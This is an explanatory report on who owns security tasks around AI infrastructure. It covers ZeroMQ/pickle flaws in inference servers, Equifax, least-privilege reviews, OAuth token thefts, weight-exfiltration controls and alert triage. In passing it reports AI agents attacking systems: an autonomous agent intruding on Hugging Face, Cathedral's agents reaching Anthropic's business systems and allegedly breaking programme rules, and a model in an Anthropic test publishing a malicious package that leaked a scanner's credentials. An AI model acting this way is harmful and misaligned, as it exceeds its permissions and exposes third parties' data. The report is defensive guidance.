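Even a team that patches every flaw it hears about can miss one that programmers have copied into other software. A large model often runs on several machines that exchange messages. Several inference servers handled these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and pickle, a Python data format that can run code when a program opens it. The servers didn't check who sent the messages, so anyone who could reach the connection could take over the server.

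*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that researchers at the security company Oligo found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then kept finding it in other projects. Developers had copied code between projects, sometimes whole files. The inference servers vLLM and SGLang had the same flaw, and SGLang's vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both.

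Meta fixed the flaw in Llama Stack in October 2024, vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM followed in May 2025, and Modular fixed Max Server in June. When Lumelsky wrote in November, SGLang had only incomplete fixes, and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. Oligo demonstrated the attack on two of the servers and found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Lumelsky reports no actual attacks that used the flaw.

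Companies track flaws by CVE number, an identifier that normally covers one flaw in one product. An insurer that searched its systems for vLLM's number in May 2025 would have found and patched vLLM, but the search would not have flagged its copy of SGLang. The developers who copied the code are best placed to notice that a flaw in one product may also affect the other, but they work for neither the insurer nor the original project. A platform engineer at the insurer who reads about a flaw in one inference server could at least ask whether the others handle messages the same way.

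SGLang's problems continued in 2026. In March, the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and developers handle newly found flaws, described further pickle flaws that version 0.5.10 fixed. It published three more vulnerabilities in May and another in July, with no patch or reply from the project's maintainers in either case. CERT Coordination Center's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) notes that the maintainers had begun to move away from pickle and advises users to keep the affected connections off untrusted networks.

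When there is no patch, the head of platform is accountable for a task her engineers can't carry out. She can ask the infrastructure team to isolate the server, have her own team switch off the affected feature, or replace SGLang with something else. Her entry in the patching column should therefore cover deciding whether to keep using the software as well as installing updates. Otherwise, a flaw could stay marked "no patch available" in a tracking system for months without anyone deciding what to do about it.

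### Equifax, 2017

The best-documented case of a patch without a clear owner involves ordinary web software. The credit bureau Equifax ran a website where consumers could dispute errors in their records. The site used Apache Struts, an open-source framework for building websites. Struts' developers published a fix for a critical flaw on 7 March 2017, and the US government's computer emergency team issued a warning the next day. On 9 March, Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 people instructions to install the patch within 48 hours.

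Nobody patched Equifax's dispute site. In a 2018 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, blamed an out-of-date mailing list. A Senate subcommittee found in 2019 that the developer who knew the company used Struts was not on the list. The developer's manager was, but didn't forward the message.

Equifax had a second chance about a week after the flaw became public, when its security staff scanned for vulnerable copies of Struts, but the scan missed the dispute site. According to the Senate report, Equifax also lacked a complete inventory of its systems, so the security team had no reliable list to check the result against.

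GAO found that attackers identified the site as vulnerable on 10 March, two days after the government's warning. The data theft began on 13 May and continued for about 76 days. The intruders found unencrypted credentials, used them to enter databases unrelated to the dispute site, and took personal data on at least 145.5 million people. An expired certificate had stopped Equifax from inspecting encrypted traffic for many months, and staff noticed the intrusion only after they replaced the certificate.

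A 96-hour process that started with the government's warning would have ended on 12 March, after the first probe but two months before the theft. Equifax's own 48-hour deadline was stricter, but it failed because the security team could send an instruction but had no dependable way to find out who had to carry it out or whether they had done so.

In its 2018 report, the House Oversight Committee blamed a lack of clear lines of authority in Equifax's IT management, which left a gap between the company's policies and what its staff did. The written patch policy gave separate duties to a business owner, a system owner and an application owner. This resembles the division of work at the insurer, but it helps little unless the company has assigned a named person to each role for each system.

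In October 2017 Equifax dismissed a senior technology manager for failing to forward the email about Struts. He was one of more than 400 people who had received it. If the company had recorded one person as accountable for patching the dispute site, the security team could have called that person on 9 March, and again two days later to ask for proof that the patch was in place.

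## Reducing privileges and controlling access

Patching Equifax's dispute site would have kept the intruders out. Even without the patch, either privilege reduction or access control could have kept the theft small. Privilege reduction would have reduced the number of databases that the credentials the intruders found could open, and access control would have blocked connections from the site to those databases.

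No team at the insurer can reduce privileges or control access alone, because the people who can tell that a permission is unnecessary are usually not the people who can remove it. Application engineers know what a program is for, for example that the claims tool looks up one policy at a time and never needs a list of all policies. The platform team issues the service account but sees only a name and a list of permissions. The infrastructure team limits machines and networks without knowing what the traffic contains. The data team classifies the data, so it knows which folder holds medical reports and which holds blank forms. Security staff review the result, often months later.

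### One job, permission by permission

The insurer's document converter opens files from strangers, so the insurer should assume that an intruder will one day control it. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) advises companies not to give such workers broad cloud credentials or cluster-level tokens, and to separate them from surrounding systems.

Suppose the insurer reviews the converter before any intruder finds it. The data team runs the converter, so that team requests every permission in the table. The approver is the head of the team named in the insurer's table of owners.

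| Permission | Before the review | After the review | Approves | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents | The whole document store | The folder of new attachments | Application | Data |
| Save text | Write and delete anywhere in the store | Add new files to one folder | Application | Data |
| Read stored credentials | Every credential in the cluster | None | Platform | Platform |
| Use the control plane | A token supplied automatically | No token that the control plane accepts | Platform | Platform |
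| Use the machine underneath | Administrator rights, access to the machine's disk | Ordinary user, one temporary folder | Platform | Platform |
| Contact the metadata service | Allowed | Blocked | Infrastructure | Infrastructure |
| Connect to other addresses | Anywhere | The document store only | Infrastructure | Infrastructure |
| Log in to the running job | All data engineers, at any time | The engineer on duty, for two hours | Data | Platform |

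The converter normally needs access only to new attachments. Twice a year, after an upgrade, it also reprocesses all the old letters, which a reviewer who watched it for a month would miss. The insurer gives that task a separate permission, which an engineer turns on for the weekend and which then expires automatically.

If the converter can only add files, an intruder who controls it can't delete letters or replace text that the claims tool already relies on. The intruder could still add a false document. Permissions can't prevent this because the converter's job is to add documents, so the application team has to treat its output as untrusted.

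The converter's permission to read every stored credential dates from the late project described earlier. According to the control plane's logs, the converter has read only one of them in the past 90 days, the password for the document store. The platform team replaces that password with a short-lived token that only the document store accepts. The team can then withdraw the permission.

The converter contacted the control plane only to read that password. Once it uses the short-lived token instead, the platform team can change one setting so that Kubernetes stops giving it a token for the control plane. Blocking the metadata service is riskier because other programs on the same machines may depend on it. The infrastructure team first needs a list of those programs from the platform team.

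With the outbound limit, an intruder inside the converter can send stolen data only to the insurer's own document store. Only the data team can say whether the limit is safe. One of its engineers may remember that the converter fetches a font from a public website when it processes an unusual document. Adding the font to the container image, which the platform team builds, is better than loosening the limit.

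Before anyone looks at the logs, the data team should write down what access it expects the converter to need, because the logs also record anything that a carelessly written script or an intruder has added. Where the list and the logs differ, somebody has to find out why. The teams then test the access limits on a copy of the converter and introduce them one at a time, so that if something breaks they know which limit caused it.

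Removing permissions later is harder to arrange, because the data team has no reason to report that it no longer needs something. The insurer therefore gives every permission an end date six months away. The head of platform is accountable for the converter's privileges, and her software withdraws each permission on its end date unless the head of data renews it and gives a reason. A forgotten renewal can stop the pipeline, so the insurer sends a warning two weeks ahead and sets all end dates on Tuesday mornings, when engineers are at work.

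### Harmless permissions that form a path

Each team could have justified its part of the original arrangement. The data team had to accept files from strangers. The platform team let the converter read credentials because only the company's own code ran there. The infrastructure team let programs inside the cluster connect freely to one another, which saved everyone time. The application team's conversation database accepted any valid credential because only the claims tool was supposed to have one. Together, these decisions meant that anyone who could send a letter had a route to every customer conversation.

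Separate reviews miss such routes because each team checks only its own permissions. Suppose four teams each manage ten permissions. The 40 permissions form 780 pairs, 600 of which combine permissions from different teams. Even if every team perfectly reviews its own permissions and every pair among them, no one reviews those 600. Routes with four links, like the one above, are even more numerous.

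Software can do this search if every team supplies its data. The security team draws a map in which each system or credential is a point and each permission is an arrow to whatever it gives access to. The software then looks for routes from any program that opens outside files to any store of customer data. Removing one arrow breaks the route, so the teams can choose the easiest one to remove. At the insurer, that is the converter's access to stored credentials. The map has to include the network and the databases as well as the cluster, or the route will appear to stop at the edge of one team's system.

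In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link on GitHub to share image-recognition models with the public. The link contained a token for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that gave access to the entire storage account instead of just the models. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations, passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages.

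The token connected two practices that were harmless on their own, sharing models and keeping backups in a private account. The Stack reports that it was valid until October 2051 and allowed writing as well as reading. Strangers could therefore have altered the models that other researchers were downloading. The exposure began in July 2020, according to iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed*, and ended in June 2023, two days after Wiz, a cloud security company, reported it.

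Microsoft (2023) found that no customer data was exposed and that no other internal service was at risk. The second finding is hard to reconcile with a backup full of keys, unless those keys had expired or opened nothing important. Microsoft also disclosed that its scan of public code had detected the link, but the result was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Someone who knew what else was in the storage account would probably have recognised the danger. Microsoft now recommends limiting such tokens to the fewest files necessary and to an hour or less. But a one-hour token is useless for publishing a model, so the researchers needed a separate public account with nothing else in it, which a platform team could have given them.

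### The Drift tokens

Credentials for outside services are easier to lose track of, because the people who set them up often work outside the insurer's five teams. Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025) quotes a description of sales staff connecting a chatbot to the customer database, marketing staff adding analytics, and the support desk installing its own tools, while nobody monitors the connections.

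Drift is the sales-software company Salesloft's chatbot for talking to visitors on customers' websites. Customers used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. An OAuth token lets one online service act in another on a customer's behalf without a password. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the resulting thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, and believe the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the intruder also had tokens for other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and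 OpenAI.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs a large network for websites, used the Drift chatbot so that visitors could contact it. The intruder used Drift's connection to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted credentials into some of the cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied text. It has seen no suspicious use of those tokens. A chatbot for greeting visitors probably doesn't need to export every past support case, so narrower rights could have prevented most of the loss. Cloudflare now advises companies to give every outside application only the access it needs. It also accepted responsibility for its choice of tools, although the break-in happened at a supplier.

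Zscaler, a security company, had already stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that its Drift token still worked in August and was due to expire at the end of the month. Sam Curry, Zscaler's head of security, said the delay was deliberate, to make sure nothing still depended on the token. The intruder took customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. SpyCloud (2025), another former Drift customer, also reported possible access to its Salesforce data. Zscaler's caution was reasonable, but as with the forgotten demonstration server, a company can check for dependencies more safely by blocking the token on the day it stops using the product, waiting for complaints, and keeping the ability to unblock it for a month.

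The identity company Okta still used Drift and lost nothing. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the intruder tried one of Okta's stolen tokens but failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Setting this up took considerable effort, including a private network connection for all Okta employees. Okta's head of security, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the work is manual and needs help from every supplier involved. Many suppliers don't offer such a restriction.

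Okta also promotes tying each token to the program that requested it, which its own products support. Both methods stop an intruder who takes a token and uses it elsewhere, but they would not reliably stop one who sends requests from inside the supplier's systems, where the address is approved and the intruder may be able to get the program's key. The Drift intruder had been inside that supplier's cloud environment, so narrower rights for the token would have been useful even at Okta. Attackers used the same approach again from late October 2025, this time with tokens from another supplier, Gainsight. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that the company's controls blocked the attack again.

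Salesloft, a Zscaler supplier, had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and, Curry believes, probably hundreds of others. A questionnaire mainly helps with the decision to buy. After the purchase, somebody has to know what the connection can read and when it should end. At the insurer, the head of sales can say whether the company still needs a chatbot, but can't judge what its token gives access to. The insurer therefore adds a row to its table for each outside connection, making the head of application accountable for the token's rights and requiring the head of sales to confirm every quarter that the connection is still needed.

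### The entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had reached internal systems at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The agents got in through sales and administration software that Anthropic buys from other companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems and report flaws.

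Cathedral's draft report says the agents found a way in within 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models. Cathedral believes this exposes a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. It says it kept its own access to data to a minimum.

Anthropic confirms the access but says it was limited to some sales, HR and IT systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off the access the same day. Anthropic also says that Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts of the timing can be right if the 12 hours cover only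 the successful attempt.

*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the systems held business contact details and basic account records for some customers. Anthropic says the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude or the company's code or model weights. It accuses Cathedral of overstating the importance for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did.

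Each side has an interest in its version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic's business depends on customers trusting it with their data. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the Washington Post's request. According to 凤凰网, he considers the findings significant and the problem common and difficult, but thinks Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Neither side has named the software or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing patch or an excessive permission mattered more.

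Anthropic's separation between business software and models seems to have held, since the access Cathedral describes doesn't include weights either. Information from business systems can still help an intruder find a model. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders reached Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, after guessing its online address from the names of earlier models. They had learned the naming pattern from a breach at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI. Such patterns leak sooner or later, so a model's access control has to keep out unauthorized people who already know its address.

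The insurer's table of owners has no rows for its sales or HR software, and none of its five teams chose either. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the supplier had confirmed a fix, so someone there had the authority to do so. The insurer would need to decide in advance whether its security team can switch off the payroll system the day before payday.

### Keys in gateways and agents

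Attackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, the AI gateway whose flaws the previous section described. Several people are often involved in setting up and paying for a gateway's keys. For example, an application developer opens a trial account with a model provider, a platform engineer copies the key into the gateway, and the finance department pays the bill. When the trial ends, the developer moves to other work and the key stays in the gateway. The platform team sees a working key and cannot tell that nobody needs it.

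The insurer can make this easier by using a separate key for each application and provider. An engineer can then withdraw one key without breaking anything else, and the bill shows which keys nobody uses. Each key also gets a spending limit and, where the provider allows it, a list of permitted models. The head of platform is accountable for the gateway, but the application's owner has to renew the key, because only that person knows whether the application is still needed.

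If a claims handler lets an AI agent use her account, the agent can do everything she can, including things it will never need to do, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them did what. The insurer should give the agent its own account, with permission to read the claim it is working on and to draft a payment for a person to approve. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler recommends that companies understand what their agents can reach, control their credentials and monitor outgoing traffic.

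That advice doesn't cover every case, as the firm explains. In one of Anthropic's tests in 2026, a model placed a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems downloaded it. The model never contacted those systems directly, so limiting its credentials for them would have made no difference. One system was a security company's scanner, which runs new packages to check whether they are dangerous, and the package sent out credentials belonging to that company. A program that runs strangers' code on purpose should have no access to useful credentials. The same rule is sensible for the insurer's converter, even though it isn't supposed to run strangers' code.

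### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions, and the developer can't take the copy back. Laboratories therefore publish stricter rules for weights than for most other data. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when it released Claude Opus 4, lists more than 100 security controls. Under these controls, two people must authorise access to weights, company computers run only approved software, and staff follow stricter procedures for changing systems. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes similar measures, including approval by several people for access to stored weights and a rule that research systems may contact only listed internet addresses.

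Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. This works because weights are very large. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Time to copy 16 megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Almost none |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | About 1 second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About 2 minutes |

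At the lowest limit, defenders would have three months to notice the theft. But the archive that an agent took out of Hugging Face was only 16 megabytes, and even the strictest limit barely delays a file that small. The limit protects weights but does almost nothing for credentials or research notes. It also has to apply to all outgoing routes combined, because a thief could otherwise send part of the model along each one. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its limits were preliminary and not yet as low as it wanted, and said the work had forced it to find out how data leaves its systems.

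The laboratories say much less about which teams run these controls. Judging by their functions, the infrastructure team would enforce the traffic limit, and the platform team would run the model store and the software that collects the two approvals. One approval should come from the research team, which knows whether the work needs the weights, and the other from someone outside that team. The security team would watch for unusual transfers, and would need the research team's schedule to tell a planned copy to another data centre from a theft.

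Two people can approve a researcher's request to copy a file, but an inference server has to load the weights whenever it starts, even if nobody is available to approve it. The server therefore needs standing permission, which makes the weights only as safe as the server's software. The second person has to approve changes to that software instead. Otherwise, one engineer could alter the server to get around the two-person rule on the laboratory's model store.

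Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before it activated the new controls. Under the amended policy, it no longer promises protection against sophisticated insiders, including some employees with access to systems that process model weights. Requiring two approvals makes theft by such a person harder, but an engineer who maintains the approval software might be able to bypass the requirement.

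### How much tight access costs researchers

Researchers complain that tight access slows their work, and laboratories partly agree. When Google DeepMind introduced its *Frontier Safety Framework* in 2024, it acknowledged that stronger security for weights may slow innovation. OpenAI said in its 2024 account that research systems are hard to secure because experiments vary widely and change quickly. Nobody knows in advance which dataset a new idea will require, so minimal permissions are much harder to define for a researcher than for a document converter. Neither company published a measurement of how much tighter security slows research.

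Research on ordinary offices suggests that the delay can also weaken security. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed employees about security rules and concluded that people tolerate a limited amount of extra effort before they look for ways around it. A researcher who waits two days for a dataset may borrow a colleague's credential or keep a private copy, and then the insurer no longer knows who has the data. The interviews weren't about AI laboratories and can't show how often this happens, but Microsoft's exposure of 38 terabytes fits the pattern, at least in that an overly broad link was quick to make.

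Access limits probably slow researchers mostly by making them wait for decisions, and a company can shorten the wait without loosening the limits. Suppose 20 researchers each make two requests a week, wait four hours for each answer and lose half of that time. The company loses 80 hours a week, the work of two full-time researchers. If 36 of the 40 requests fit a pattern that the data and security teams have already approved, software can grant them immediately and set a date for the access to end. The loss falls to eight hours a week, and the approvers have time to read the remaining four requests.

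The company should also track how many access requests approvers refuse. If they have granted all of the last 500, either researchers ask only for what they need or nobody is reading the requests. Comparing a sample of requests with what the researchers later used would show which. Granting access to model weights automatically would be a mistake, because a wrong approval can't be undone. Researchers can do much of their work through an inference server that answers questions without giving them the weights file, and they need no permission to copy the weights for that work.

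## Runtime detection: who sees an attack and who acts on it

Tight permissions make an intruder easier to notice. After the insurer's review, the document converter does not need to request stored credentials from the control plane, so a request for one probably means something is wrong. The control plane refuses the request and logs it. But the platform team keeps that log, only the data team is sure that the converter never needs a credential, and everyone expects the security team to raise the alarm.

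### What each team's logs would show

An intruder leaves traces in several kinds of telemetry, most of which the security team doesn't produce. The table shows the earlier example of the insurer as it was before the review, when an intruder could enter through the converter and copy the application team's customer conversations.

| Telemetry | Who produces it | Who can usually read it | Who knows what is normal | What the attack would leave there |
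|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes on the worker | Platform, with a sensor on each node | Platform and security | Data | The converter starts a program it has never needed |
| Cluster audit log | Platform | Platform; security if it gets a copy | Platform and data | The converter's account reads many stored credentials |
| Cloud account log | Infrastructure | Infrastructure and security | Infrastructure | Use of the machine's cloud credentials from a new address, if the intruder takes them |
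| Application log | Application | Application only | Application | Nothing |
| Data access log | Application for conversations, data for documents | The team that runs the store | The same team | Far more conversations read than on a normal day |

Elastic warns that when an intruder runs code on a worker, the logs show it under the worker's own account. An analyst therefore has to judge what the code does rather than which account ran it. Rapid7 suggests looking for data-processing jobs that unexpectedly read secrets or contact internal services, but someone from the data team has to decide what is unexpected.

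Failed requests can also help reveal an attack, because a program with a fixed task seldom requests things it isn't allowed to have. Most of the Hugging Face intruder's actions failed. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that every destructive request the intruder sent to the cloud provider was a dry run, which tests whether an action would work without carrying it out. An infrastructure team that only watches for broken or missing machines would have missed these requests. Cloud account logs normally record dry runs, so a detection rule that covers attempted actions could have caught them.

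When a claims handler opens a conversation, the claims tool records the request in the application log and the database logs the read. The intruder went straight to the database, so the application log has no requests matching those reads. Comparing the two logs would reveal the theft, but engineers who use logs to fix faults have little reason to compare them.

Security analysts often can't read application logs, because the logs may contain what customers wrote. The application team can send them a reduced copy with the time, the account and the number of records read. Kutscher reports intruders who stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. The team that produces a log usually pays to store it and gains little from keeping it longer, so the security team should probably pay for the extra months it requests.

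Monitoring also has to start as soon as a system is running. In a summary of its yearly threat report, Microsoft (2026) gives a median of 5.3 hours between a container starting and the first attempt to exploit it. If the insurer adds new systems to its monitoring once a month, a demonstration server could face its first attack weeks before anyone monitors it.

### Credentials gone in 86 seconds

In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Microsoft researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026) reconstructed an attack on an inference server in a Kubernetes cluster on Microsoft's cloud. A malicious software package arrived in the server's pod, and 86 seconds later credentials had left the cluster. The attacker did not need to exploit a published vulnerability or escape the container.

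The attack produced at least two visible events, and both looked routine. The first was a package installation on the running server. This happens thousands of times a day in machine-learning clusters, because frameworks fetch missing libraries when they start and researchers' notebooks rebuild their environments, so security teams got tired of the alerts and switched them off. The second was a request to the metadata service for credentials. Many AI programs make such requests for legitimate reasons, and Sharma and Sedai found that an attacker's requests look identical.

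One compromised pod of this kind can yield credentials for the cluster, for the system that builds and releases software, and for the cloud account. At the insurer, these would give an attacker access to several teams' systems. Sharma and Sedai also found that 51% of the program identities they observed in production were completely inactive. These are the easiest identities to monitor because any activity is suspicious, but deleting them would be better.

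Sharma and Sedai, who work on a security product, accept that most breaches still take hours or days. But a small experiment suggests 86 seconds is at least plausible for this kind of target. For CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), a researcher left decoy cloud keys on an imitation AI system for five days. Six separate operators found them, and most of the keys were used within 90 seconds of being taken.

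No analyst can read an alert, understand it and intervene in 86 seconds. The platform team can do more beforehand by building every package into the container image and forbidding installation at run time, so that an install is rare enough to deserve an alert. Researchers would lose some convenience, so the insurer could apply the rule only to systems that serve customers. The rule wouldn't stop every attack of this type. In the incidents that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed, the company's own release system delivered the malicious code, because the attacker had altered a model file or used a legitimate credential to sign it. Whoever runs the release system would have to catch such a file before it reaches the cluster.

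### One malicious install in 10,000

A company that can't forbid such installs has to pick out the bad ones. Suppose the insurer's cluster installs 10,000 packages a day and one is malicious. A rule catches a malicious install with probability 0.9 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On an average day it produces 0.9 real alerts and 0.01 × 9,999, or about 100, false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

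0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) = 0.9%

Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* estimates that an analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift. The company sells software that does this work, but if its estimate is even roughly right, this one rule would occupy three to five analysts a day, so turning it off is understandable.

Now suppose the security team raises an alert only when a second signal from another team's logs accompanies the first. The second signal appears in 80% of attacks and in 1% of the false alerts.

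| | First rule alone | With the second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts a day | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| False alerts a day | 100 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 42% |
| Share of attacks missed | 10% | 28% |

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 to get 0.72 assumes that the second signal is as common in attacks the rule catches as in those it misses. The figure of one false alert a day assumes that harmless events that set off the first signal are no more likely than others to set off the second. This assumption is more doubtful. For example, if the second signal is a request to the metadata service, a restarting inference server might produce both within a minute. If that happened in 20% of the first signal's false alerts, requiring both signals would still leave 20 false alerts a day, and only 3.5% of all alerts would be real.

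A better second signal would be use of the pod's credentials from an address outside the company, which the infrastructure team's cloud log would show. Harmless restarts don't cause this, but it appears later in the attack, after the attacker has stolen the credentials.

Most companies also see far fewer than one malicious package a day. With one a month, about 2% of alerts would be real after adding the second signal, rather than 42%. The arrangement is still worth having, because analysts would get only about one alert a day and would have time to read it, even if it were nearly always false.

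The extra missed attacks matter, but the insurer can reduce them by waking someone only when both signals appear and queuing single-signal alerts for working hours. Kutscher recommends treating even routine malware alerts as urgent, since they may be the start of something larger. With 100 false alerts a day, the insurer can't treat every alert that way, but it could do so for alerts from the few machines that hold powerful credentials.

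Matching the two signals requires cooperation between teams. The worker's sensor records a pod, while the cloud log records an identity that several pods may have used, so the platform team has to supply a record of which pod had which identity at what time. The teams' clocks also have to agree, and if one log arrives an hour late, the alert will be an hour late too.

Microsoft (2026) considers correlation one of the most valuable things defenders control, because it reveals attacks that are invisible in any single kind of telemetry. Cardiet (2026) argues similarly in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, noting that the logs from that intrusion recorded stolen credentials as successful logins and that no single source covered the whole route. Microsoft, Elastic and Cardiet's employer, Vectra AI, all sell products that correlate signals, but Elastic warns that attackers can evade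 rules about sequences of events more easily than rules about a single telling outcome. Some events are serious enough to justify an alert without a second signal. For example, if the insurer's converter creates a pod with access to a machine's disk, the duty analyst should hear about it at once.

### How fast intruders move

Breakout time, the usual measure of an intruder's speed, runs from first access to the first lateral movement. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that tracks over 280 attacking groups, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, down from an implied average of about 48 minutes in 2024. Feminella and Keyes (2026), in *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, found an average of 34 minutes across thousands of incidents that their company, ReliaQuest, investigated in 2025. Other publishers measure different intervals. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit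 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives the time to data theft in more than 750 major cases, and Kutscher gives the time before one criminal group passes its access to another.

| Source | Cases | Interval from first access | Typical time | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Criminal intrusions, 2025 | To lateral movement | 29 minutes (average) | 27 seconds |
| Feminella and Keyes | Thousands of incidents, 2025 | To lateral movement | 34 minutes (average) | 4 minutes |
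| KBI.Media | Over 750 major cases, October 2024 to September 2025 | To data theft | 72 minutes (fastest quarter of cases) | Not given |
| Kutscher | Mandiant's investigations, 2025 | To hand-off to a second group | 22 seconds (median) | Not given |

The median hand-off time of 22 seconds is the most quoted of these figures but the least useful for planning. It was over eight hours in 2022, and it fell so far partly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. It is therefore a poor guide to when the intruder will reach another system. The two breakout averages are better guides. They come from different companies and are within five minutes of each other, although the fastest cases differ ninefold. Neither average is specific to AI clusters, and both companies sell products or services for faster response.

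Recent evidence suggests that attacks are getting faster. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that AI had shortened the search for credentials and lateral movement from days to minutes. Microsoft's summary for security chiefs adds that attacks run by AI are still few and that people direct most complex intrusions.

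Many intruders work slowly. Kutscher reports that the median intrusion took 14 days to discover, up from 11 the year before, and that the median for espionage was 122 days. A company that prepares only for fast attacks will miss these slower ones, and a weekly report that people read carefully may be more useful for catching them than a pager.

### From an alert to a disconnected machine

For years, security teams aimed to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it in 60. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) calls this rule obsolete. Sixty minutes is twice the average breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes to move from the first compromised system to another. In a real incident, responders also spend much of their time trying to find each other.

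Suppose the security team raises an alert that an intruder may control one of the insurer's nodes. The quickest remedy is to isolate the node, which means cutting its network connections while leaving it running. But the infrastructure team owns the node, and the platform team's software runs on it. The minutes below are invented.

| Step | Analyst needs the owner's consent | Analyst may act alone | Software acts |
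|---|---|---|---|
| Logs arrive and the rule raises an alert | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Analyst reads the alert | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Analyst finds and reaches the owner | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner works out what would stop | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolation takes effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 14 | 4 |

Asking for consent takes 27 of the 41 minutes. Skipping that step would let the insurer isolate the node 15 minutes before an average criminal intruder moves on, instead of 12 minutes after. Better detection rules couldn't save as much time, because the first two steps take only 13 minutes together. None of the three versions would have stopped the credentials from leaving in Sharma and Sedai's case, though the fastest might have limited what the attacker did with them.

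These times apply only if somebody is at work. Weekday office hours from nine to five cover 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an attack that starts at a random time has a 76% chance of starting outside them. Attackers may not choose when to start at random. According to noze's daily counts, about two thirds of the recovered actions in the Hugging Face intrusion fell on the Saturday and Sunday.

The insurer needs only an analyst and a platform engineer on call. The analyst can decide whether an alert is serious, and the engineer can carry out most of the isolations and reverse a mistaken one. The other teams supply a phone number and accept that the analyst may act before they answer. If the insurer buys its night and weekend monitoring from another company, the contract has to specify whether that company's analysts may isolate machines or only email the insurer.

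Someone also has to receive warnings from outside. According to Kutscher, organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases and heard from somebody else in the rest. A message to the company's security address on Friday evening is as urgent as an alert, so the duty analyst should read it.

How much the analyst may do alone should depend on what a mistake would interrupt:

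| Action | Who may order it at any hour | Whom they tell at once | What a mistake interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off one converter pod | Duty analyst, or software | Data | A few letters wait |
| Suspend one service account | Duty analyst | The team whose program uses it | That program |
| Isolate one node | Duty analyst | Infrastructure and platform | Everything on the node |
| Isolate the inference server | Duty analyst, after trying the application team for five minutes | Application and platform | Drafting of replies |
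| Disconnect the whole cluster | Head of platform, her deputy or the head of security | All heads of team | Every AI service |

The five-minute rule for the inference server settles what happens when nobody answers. Without it, a cautious analyst would keep calling. The analyst also needs written assurance that management won't punish a mistaken isolation made under these rules, because an analyst who fears blame for an outage has good reason to wait.

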